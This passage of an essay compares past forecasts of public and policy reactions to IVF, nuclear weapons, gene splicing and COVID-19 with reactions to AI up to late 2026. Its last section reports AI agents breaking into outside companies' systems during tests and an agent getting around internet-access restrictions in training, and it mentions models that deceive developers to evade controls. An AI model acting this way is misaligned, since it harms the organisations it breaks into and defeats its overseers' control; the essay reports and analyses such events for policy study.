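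The wording of Gallup's question probably also raised support for IVF. It asked people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let couples have a child who otherwise couldn't. The reason for favouring it was the more touching one, and people who worried about discarded embryos or the health of the child had no answer that fitted. Gallup also asked the question straight after one about the baby in the news, whereas in 1969 Harris could only ask about something that hadn't happened yet. Comparing the two polls therefore can't separate the effect of the birth from the effect of the questions, or from nine years of other changes.

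The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, disputes the claim that the public was horrified by IVF at first and later accepted it. It says the first reaction to Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was joy and hope, and it accuses people who face public opposition to cloning and "designer babies" of rewriting the history. If that is right, the public may have had less horror to overcome than Bailey supposes.

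Australian polls give a cleaner measure of how attitudes changed afterwards. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs et al.) reports on 14 polls over 20 years that asked whether people approved of IVF for married couples who couldn't have children. Approval rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, or 0.45 points a year. This was somewhat faster than the median attitude in the GSS, but far from a wholesale change of opinion. Most of the approval recorded in 2001 already existed in 1981, the year of a run of IVF births in Australia.

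Americans still give very different answers about IVF depending on which part of it a question brings to mind. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 82% called IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% accepted the destruction of unused frozen embryos, which often accompanies it, according to Illinois Baptist. That 33-point gap is wider than the 22-point difference between the 60% who favoured IVF in 1978 and the 82% in 2024. The 1978 and 2024 figures come from different questions, because Gallup's annual survey of moral values first included IVF in 2024, according to *IVF acceptable only because public isn't aware of human price tag*, an article from the British anti-abortion group SPUC.

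People don't always come to accept a technology once it exists. Scientists have cloned animals since the 1990s, but acceptance of animal cloning fell from 31% in 2001 to a record low of 27% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. IVF has given people children, while few Americans can name anything animal cloning has done for them. Whether superintelligent AI gains acceptance as IVF did, or fails to as cloning has, may depend on what people first get from it, which a poll taken beforehand can't measure.

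### Attitudes to AI since 2021

The Pew Research Center (2026) runs the longest American survey series considered here. It asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
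| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change happened between two surveys less than eight months apart. Even at a turnover of 2% a year, new adults can account for little more than one of those 14 points, so the rest must come from people who changed their answers. The shift also can't be explained by a change in wording, because Pew had switched to the present question by December 2022, when the result was almost the same as in 2021. The 2021 question asked about "computer programs" that learn tasks such as recognising speech.

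The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's first days had little effect on these figures. The series can't show whether people became concerned over the following months because they used such systems, read about them or heard experts' warnings.

Concern has been flat since 2023, although AI has become far more capable. The 2026 survey questioned 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes after 2023 could be sampling error. A forecaster who extended the trend from 2021 to 2023 would have expected the share who are more concerned to reach about 75% by 2026. A forecaster who started from 2023 would have correctly expected no change, but might miss the next jump. An average yearly rate is therefore a poor basis for forecasting attitudes that change suddenly and then level off.

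The flat line may also hide changes in how worried people are, because someone who is slightly uneasy and someone who expects a catastrophe can both answer "more concerned". Answers to a more specific question did change. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* reports that young adults have become more worried and less excited about AI, so average concern may not fall as people who grew up with AI replace their elders.

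The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI and other possible minds, runs a nationally representative American survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The institute reports that between 2021 and 2023 people came to expect more harm from AI, but also became more inclined to attribute minds to AI systems and to feel moral concern for them. Polls about danger alone would miss the growth in moral concern. The median respondent in 2023 expected sentient AI within five years.

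AIMS also suggests that support for regulation could change even if people's views of AI do not. Later analysis by the Sentience Institute found that trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems predicts people's support for measures such as slowing development or banning data centres, as does the risk they see in AI. Trust in government can collapse for reasons unrelated to AI.

Americans are also unrepresentative of people elsewhere. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. A forecast of public reaction based on American data could therefore be wrong about other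 countries even today. If the first superintelligent system comes from a country where people are mostly hopeful about AI, the American figures may matter less than their number suggests.

### Polls about superintelligence

Pollsters have asked about superintelligence itself only recently, and mostly for organisations that want tighter rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against a race to build such systems, published an American survey in October 2025. In it, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The survey also found that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. The institute believes this was the first large US public survey on the subject, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with.

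Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the results by claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure does not support this, because the other 95% include anyone who had no opinion, and a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first. The 64% who agreed to wait for a scientific consensus is a more informative figure, but it does not show what people would want if scientists still disagreed after twenty years, or if China did not wait.

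The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. For most policies, respondents had to choose between the policy and the strongest objection to it, and the poll framed several questions in more than one way. Voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. The institute is an advocacy group, and it drew its respondents from opt-in online panels, which can bias results in ways that the stated 4.2-point margin of error does not cover.

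Both results may be accurate, but a politician who read only the 2025 poll might conclude that voters want development stopped for now, while one who read only the 2026 poll might conclude that they want it to continue under supervision. Much the same difficulty arose with IVF and frozen embryos, and it is likely to be worse for superintelligence because nobody has any experience of it. Rosenfeld notes, following the political scientist John Zaller, that people with no experience of a subject tend to follow the views of prominent leaders. If the two American parties took opposite sides on superintelligence, opinion might divide along party lines within a few years, whatever people answered in 2025.

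### From opinion to reaction

Salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with their other concerns, can change much faster than agreement with a policy. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. During 1963, the year of the March on Washington, the share who named civil rights or race rose from about 5% to 50%. The median attitude in the GSS would need almost two centuries to move that far. By 1965, the share naming civil rights or race had fallen below 20%.

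A government is much more likely to act on an issue when half the country calls it the most important problem, so forecasting how people will react to an AI accident requires estimating salience as well as agreement. Pew's 52% measures only agreement. Hobbhahn's story, in which people are concerned and then forget, could come true even if they all keep telling pollsters that they favour regulation.

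Events can also make a survey out of date within days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The survey closed just before news that autonomous OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of the survey's organisers warns readers to keep this timing in mind. The Pew and AI Policy Institute polls of June 2026 also predate the news.

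Even strong and lasting opinions affect policy only through institutions, so an accurate poll may not predict policy. In 1974, under pressure from anti-abortion groups, the US Congress stopped federal funding for clinical research on embryos, including research on IVF. A majority of Americans favoured IVF in 1978, but Medical Xpress (2017) reports that federal money was still unavailable for such research almost four decades later.

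The law did catch up with opinion on same-sex marriage, but this depended on who sat on the Supreme Court. Voters had rejected same-sex marriage in nearly three dozen state referendums by 2008. The court legalized it nationwide in 2015 by five votes to four, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the decision. Kennedy got his seat because the Senate rejected Robert Bork in 1987 and a second nominee withdrew over his marijuana use. Rosenfeld has little doubt that Bork would have voted against legalization. In 1987 hardly anyone expected the choice between Bork and Kennedy to matter for gay rights, because both had ruled against the gay side in the cases that came before them.

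## Past reactions to nuclear weapons, gene splicing and COVID-19

A forecast of how a society will react to an event can fail because the forecaster misreads her own society, as the experiments on imagined reactions showed, or because the society changes before the event. We can roughly tell which happened with an old forecast by asking whether it would have been right if the event had come the next day. If it would have been wrong even then, the forecaster misread her society; otherwise, something changed later. Studying people more carefully can reduce misreading, but it does much less to prevent errors caused by later change.

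### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago tried to predict how the world would react to the atomic bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the American government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, but to show it first to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

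The Franck Report's best prediction was the arms race. It said that without effective international control, the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and Britain followed in 1952 (National Security Archive, 2005). American intelligence was less accurate, and an estimate sent out five days before the Soviet test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to *Predicting Proliferation*, a history of nuclear forecasts (Yusuf, 2009).

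Much changed between 1945 and 1949, including the collapse of the wartime alliance, but the prediction held because it depended only on other governments wanting the bomb and American secrecy not stopping them. Franck and his colleagues pointed out that foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, and that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, probably had uranium. They were less accurate about the later arms race. They expected rivals to catch up in eight or ten years, but an American estimate of 1969 still described the Soviet Union as seeking "rough parity".

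The scientists also misjudged the American public. Polls had shown that Americans opposed using poison gas against Japan, even if it would shorten the war. They inferred from this that it was "not at all certain" that the public would support using the atomic bomb first. Two months later, just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved. Two months is too short for American values to have changed much, so the scientists had probably chosen the wrong comparison. The firebombing of Tokyo in March, which caused little protest in the United States, would have been a better guide than poison gas.

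In fairness, the forecast was about a public that understood what atomic explosions do. Gallup questioned people who knew almost nothing about radiation and had just learnt that the war was ending. But a forecast about calm, well-informed citizens is of little use if nobody asks the public until the bombs have fallen and the war is won.

### Hopes for international control

In November 1945 Albert Einstein wrote in *The Atlantic* that the bomb might frighten the human race into putting its international affairs in order, which it would not do without fear. He favoured a world government, and some governments briefly discussed giving up a good deal of sovereignty. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told delegates to a United Nations commission that they were choosing "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005) when he presented a plan for international control of atomic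 energy.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs once international controls were working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reviewed the years 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when people face an existentially dangerous technology, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Einstein was right that fear would make governments consider things they would normally reject, but they didn't go as far as he had hoped.

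This looks mostly like a misreading. Stalin had ordered his scientists to speed up their own bomb project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so the Soviet government was not waiting to see what the United Nations would offer. Relations did get worse during 1946, which can't have helped. But according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American report on which Baruch based his plan already depended on cooperation between Washington and Moscow. Franck and his colleagues had also seen the obstacle, writing that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a treaty, but they thought it could be overcome. They correctly identified what governments wanted but gave too little weight to the distrust between them.

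### Kennedy's warning

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, President Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's pessimism to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given him a month earlier. McNamara listed eight more countries that might have the bomb by 1973: Australia, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden and West Germany. In 1966 the British analyst Leonard Beaton published an even gloomier forecast.

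| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 new nuclear states by 1973 | 2 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 10 in total by 1970 | 6 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 or 20 in total by 1975 | 7 |
| Beaton, 1966 | up to 32 in total by 1995 | 8 |

The right-hand column includes Israel from 1967, although Israel has never admitted having the bomb, and India from its first test in 1974. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts the current number of nuclear-armed states at nine, fewer than Kennedy feared there would be in 1970. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

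Kennedy's prediction was a conditional warning. When a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, he said that his figures would apply "unless we are successful". That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. If these treaties limited the number of nuclear powers, Kennedy's warning may have helped prevent what he feared, as in Schubert's examples of sleepwalk bias.

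The NPT probably doesn't deserve most of the credit, though. In January 1966, two years before the treaty existed, American intelligence already thought India was the only country likely to start a weapons programme within several years. Bunk, a history website, calls the early NPT "more signal than barrier", since France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed outside it.

Forecasters around 1960 tended to assume that countries able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. But two years later Beaton and the science writer John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to make them since 1957 but did not want to. McNamara's memorandum rated the motivation of ten countries as low or very low, including Canada, Italy and Japan. When Kennedy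 gave the public his figures in 1963, he left out those ratings, which could have improved his forecast.

In 1985 an American intelligence review of these forecasts found both sources of error. It concluded that fewer countries had moved towards the bomb mainly because their incentives "have not been as strong as once thought", which suggests that the forecasters had misread other countries from the start. It added that where incentives had changed over the previous decade, the bomb's drawbacks had almost always grown and its benefits had shrunk. By this account, those changes made the forecasts even less accurate.

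Beaton's forecasts also show how much a single event can sway an expert. In 1962 he and Maddox expected that most countries able to build the bomb would continue to choose not to. China tested a bomb in 1964, and by 1966 he was predicting up to 32 nuclear states. A forecaster who revises her view of AI policy after each accident could overreact in the same way.

Some of the forecasts were good. Yusuf found that every country that eventually built the bomb had been on analysts' lists of countries that might. Four of the eight countries McNamara listed eventually built it, and all of the other four except Sweden were under American protection. Analysts were also right that no other country would match the two superpowers' arsenals. SIPRI estimates that Russia and the United States still hold about 83% of the world's usable warheads. Large arsenals take decades and a lot of money to build, so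 predicting that no one would match them was safer than predicting what a particular government would decide.

### Why nobody used the bomb again

Franck and his colleagues thought an arms race was likely to lead to war. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow went further and called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

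Official statements from the 1950s would have misled a forecaster too. In October 1953 President Eisenhower approved a policy under which the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and in 1955 he said he saw no reason not to use them against military targets as one would use a bullet. But in September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and noted that no nation had used one for 19 years. Schelling thought those years had become a reason for restraint, since whoever broke the tradition would destroy something valuable. He observed that the Soviet Union seemed not even to consider using the bomb in the 1980s, when it faced a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan.

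This is a clear case of values changing after a forecast. But some of the restraint already existed in 1953, when Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "taboo" on nuclear weapons and said the government must find a way to remove it. Anyone who took the official policy at face value therefore misread the government's position at the time and also failed to foresee how values would change.

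Luck may also explain part of the record. If the chance of nuclear use had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without it would be under 2%, so the average risk was almost certainly lower than that. At 1% a year the chance is 44%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. We can't learn much from the record about which of these is nearer the truth, although a yearly risk of 1% would be far more alarming. Snow was wrong to claim certainty, but an estimate of one in ten for the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s might have been about right.

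The conditions behind this restraint may also be weakening. SIPRI reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and that a third consecutive conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of usable warheads grew by about 130 in a year.

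### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried about what would happen if altered bacteria escaped from a laboratory. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or splicing in DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. No law required it, but as far as anyone knows, almost every laboratory complied.

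In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments suspected to be more dangerous. In their published statement, they proposed starting with strong protection and adjusting it as people learned more about the risks. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on this approach for the research it funded. The rules set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for some work and banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

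Some of the scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians away, but at first it seemed to draw them in. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier experiments while a board of local citizens studied the subject. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on gene splicing in 1977. A forecaster that spring would have had good reason to expect a strict federal law.

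Congress never passed a law regulating gene-splicing research. The citizens' board in Cambridge had already recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the city council agreed. Researchers found that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and that viral DNA carried by bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. No serious accident occurred. In 1978 scientists used altered bacteria to make human insulin, which gave patients and investors a reason to support the technology. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules from January 1979 and several more times over the next few years.

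A prediction that Americans would demand strict rules for gene splicing was correct in 1976 but out of date by about 1980, because people knew more about the risks and companies had begun to make money from the technology. This happened even though few voters had died and many of the same scientists and officials were still in charge. The Asilomar statement had allowed for such a change. Its drafters couldn't know what later experiments would show, but they expected the rules to follow the evidence, and that expectation outlasted the rules. Forecasters who can't predict what a society will learn may still be able to predict how it will use new knowledge, at least while the same kind of people are making the decisions.

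Experience with gene splicing did not lead to acceptance everywhere. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops from 1998 until 2004. An American who had watched the fears of the 1970s fade would probably not have expected this. The early medical uses of gene splicing, like IVF, gave people something they badly wanted, but modified maize mostly benefited farmers and seed companies. It also reached European shoppers soon after the "mad cow disease" scandal had damaged their trust in food regulators.

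### COVID-19

In October 2019 two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index. It ranked 195 countries by how well they could prevent and handle epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th. On 26 February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference about the new coronavirus.

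By the end of 2021 the United States had reported roughly 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, Vietnam about 330 and New Zealand about 10. This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the index. Americans are older on average than the Vietnamese, New Zealand is a remote island country that could close its borders, and countries with better laboratories record more of their deaths. The index's publishers had also warned that no country was fully prepared. But nobody relying on the ranking would have expected the top two countries to do so badly.

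Hardly anything relevant changed in the five months between the index's publication and the first American lockdowns. The United States had the same president, agencies, laws and voters. The index gave heavy weight to resources such as laboratories, plans and legal powers, which didn't show whether leaders would act quickly or people would follow advice. Forecasters around 1960 had made a similar mistake when they assumed that countries able to build a nuclear bomb would build one, though their forecasts were too pessimistic, while the index was too optimistic. Similarly, a government may have an agency that can shut down dangerous AI systems but fail to use it.

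On 16 March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They said the estimates assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, and that this scenario was unlikely. Like Kennedy's figures, these were a warning. People who read them as a forecast made a different mistake about behaviour by assuming that everyone would carry on as normal during a deadly epidemic.

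People changed their behavior when COVID-19 spread. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare nearby American businesses under different local rules in the spring of 2020. Customer visits fell by about 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of this. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect, and fell further in counties with more reported deaths. Lifting the state orders produced an equally modest recovery.

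An invented model shows why this matters so much. Let $D$ be the number of deaths per million people each day, and let $N$ be the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. Suppose $N$ is 2.5 when nobody is worried, and that people see less of each other as deaths rise, so that

$$N(D) = \frac{2.5}{1 + D/4}$$

At six deaths a day, $N$ is exactly 1 and the epidemic neither grows nor shrinks. If deaths fall below six, people relax and infections rise. If deaths go above six, people become more careful and infections fall. Forecasters took to calling this the "control system", because it works like a thermostat. (The model leaves out immunity, which would bring deaths down over time.)

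Suppose a neighbouring country imposes a lockdown that cuts infections by 40%, which lowers the 2.5 in the formula to 1.5. Its deaths settle at two a day. A forecaster who treats behaviour as fixed, with an $N$ of 2.5 in one country and 1.5 in the other, would expect the country without a lockdown to have about 165 times as many new cases after ten rounds of infection. In the model, it ends up with three times as many. Even this difference may be too large, because people already staying at home out of fear have few contacts left for a lockdown to prevent.

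*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes how its writer made this mistake about COVID-19. The writer did not foresee how much people would avoid infection voluntarily, and so predicted too large a difference between countries with and without lockdowns. In hindsight, lockdowns saved fewer lives than the writer had expected, but they also did less economic damage, since frightened customers would have stayed away anyway. The writer suggests checking whether the parts of a forecast are consistent with each other. For example, anyone who pictures overflowing hospitals and full restaurants at the same time should notice that the two don't fit together.

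People become more careful as deaths rise and less careful as they fall, but deaths follow infections by about three weeks, so people respond to the epidemic as it was three weeks ago. This delay produces waves. If infections are doubling every week, then by the time deaths reach one a day, infections that have already happened will push them to eight, well above the level at which the epidemic would settle. People then become very cautious, infections fall, and a few weeks later, when deaths have fallen too, people go out again. A forecaster who asked people about their plans at the peak of a wave would have found them far more careful than they were two months later.

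As the pandemic went on, people grew tired of precautions, and vaccines and new variants altered the danger. In the model, if people become so used to the deaths that 8 replaces 4 in the formula, the settling point doubles from six deaths a day to twelve. But the early forecasts failed within weeks, long before these changes. A forecaster can get a society's reaction badly wrong even if the society hasn't changed, because she may know what people are doing now but not how they would respond to different conditions.

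### How far these cases carry over

Three cases are too few to show how often each source of error occurs, and it is easy to choose them with hindsight. People remember Kennedy's warning because it was dramatic and the world turned out so differently, but they forget routine correct predictions, such as that Norway would not build a bomb. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) offers a check on this because it collected close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct, though some were easy to get right because most countries never try to build a bomb. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and the study concludes that the analysts had learned from their early failures.

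The nuclear analysts could learn because they had many countries to assess and survived their mistakes. The biologists at Asilomar could learn from years of small experiments, and during the pandemic people saw new death figures every day. A society's opportunities to learn about superintelligent AI in similar ways depend on how gradually the technology arrives and how serious the early accidents are.

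All three cases also involved things that could not take part in the debate about them. Neither a bomb nor altered bacteria could try to influence a president or the Cambridge city council. The virus is the closest to an exception, since new variants spread partly by evading people's immunity, but it could not persuade people to take risks. A superintelligent AI might write the news reports about an accident, advise the officials investigating it or hide the accident altogether. People became more careful in 2020 because they could see deaths rising, and they couldn't have responded to figures that were hidden from them.

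## Reactions to AI since 2022, compared with predictions

Between 2013 and 2023, several people who worried about advanced AI predicted how society would respond to it, and some of their predictions can now be checked against events. This is a more direct test than comparisons with bombs, bacteria or a virus, because the predictions were about AI itself. But the AI that people have reacted to so far is well short of superintelligence, and the oldest prediction is only thirteen years old.

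### What people predicted

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He asked whether government and company leaders would cope with human-level AI if nobody made a special effort to help them. He gave an argument for hope and credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details.

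1. If visible signals come before human-level AI, leaders will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will come first.
3. So leaders will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, they will handle AI well.

In support of step 1, Muehlhauser noted that governments had taken effective measures against asteroids and spent heavily on climate change. In support of step 2, he noted that computers had mostly improved smoothly at vision, speech and games. He was not much reassured, because leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning. He also put the chance of no visible signals above 10% and expected the safety measures to fall short. Someone more hopeful, who gave steps 1, 2 and 4 an 80% chance each, would still put the chance that every step holds at only 51%.

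In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered his question with "probably not". He also collected other people's opinions, which he said were not a representative sample. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought there might be a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down, probably too late to make a difference. The economist James Miller feared that rival countries would race at full speed even if they knew that haste could destroy the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. He expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that human-level AI was coming, and he expected governments and researchers to grow more concerned as this became clear.

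MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders. The essay opens with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only three of the eight groups of three students responded. If each student in a group had independently had a 75% chance of responding, at least one would have responded in 98% of the groups.

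Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each student tries to appear calm while watching the others, who also appear calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

He predicted that no such alarm would sound for AGI before AGI itself was running. There might be warning signs, but experts would always be able to argue about what they meant. He also thought that heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about extinction. He expected any general panic to come from something like a Hollywood film, focus on relatively trivial dangers and match the real timing of AGI only by coincidence. He also proposed a "law of continued failure", which holds that a badly failing institution will not become competent after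 its next shock.

Hobbhahn published his story of forgotten accidents, *The next decades might be wild* (2022), about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He set the virus, the cult and the rogue medical AI in the 2030s, though by April 2023 he expected many of that decade's events to happen before 2030. In the story, the virus leads to no major law, and people forget it within a week. But people in the 2030s also demand regulation of AI companies, much as they demanded regulation of banks after the 2008 crisis, and governments pass laws that improve their ratings but achieve almost nothing. Schubert's objection, that such incidents would alarm people far more than an oil spill, applies only to the story's claim that the public would forget them.

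Barnett made his forecast of stricter regulation in 2023, soon after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. His estimate of 60–90% for American rules on deception was partly a reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and did not expect governments to adopt any tests that a deceptive AI couldn't defeat. Barnett's examples of requirements that would count included testing a model in a simulation, using a second model as a lie detector, and searching a model's inner workings for hidden motives. He also posted a question on Manifold, a prediction market, with more precise conditions that should make the forecast easier to score.

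### Rules that came and went

For most of 2023, events favoured those who had expected society to pay attention to AI risk. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 30 October Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results. Two days later Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. Barnett observed that all this happened while AI was still fairly harmless, and he thought the timing suggested that the main cause was impressive language models rather than campaigning by people like himself.

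President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. The reversal resulted from an election, and it happened even though AI had become more capable in that time. Anyone who expected federal rules to tighten with each advance was therefore wrong about this period.

States went the other way. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 but signed a narrower one in 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. That last requirement is close to Barnett's subject, but the law doesn't require anyone to test for deception. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

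Federal politicians may still override these laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state regulation of AI, and the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, replied that only Congress could set a national framework that overrides state laws. At the end of 2025, California had more binding rules on frontier AI than the federal government did, a possibility few of the predictions had considered.

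### The warning shots of 2026

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that might change policy or opinion. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes it from Yudkowsky's fire alarm. An AI trying to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot, while an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. People have proposed many such thresholds, including chess, Go and driving, and AI has passed them without general agreement that AGI was close.

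In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic soon disclosed that some of its models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. These incidents were much less harmful than the accidents in Hobbhahn's story. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November note from the law firm Baker Botts, says that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused more than a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths.

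The July breach was like the smoke Yudkowsky described, because people could disagree about what it meant. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. Readers could reasonably conclude either that AI agents will attack strangers to complete a task, or that a company told its software to hack and then failed to contain it.

The companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for external evaluators in the laboratories and coordination on the speed of progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Later that month one of OpenAI's agents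 got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company announced a wider pause on work with its most capable models and reportedly shelved a release planned for October.

Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

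However, the bill might not have covered the breach that preceded it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Barnett worried more about badly designed rules than about a lack of rules, and this is a small example of the problem. Lawmakers can still amend the bill, which was waiting in committee at the end of November.

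More proposals followed in the autumn. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. In November, another cross-party group published an outline for AI safety legislation, presented in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

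Anthropic also gave Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the government would have to persuade a federal judge.

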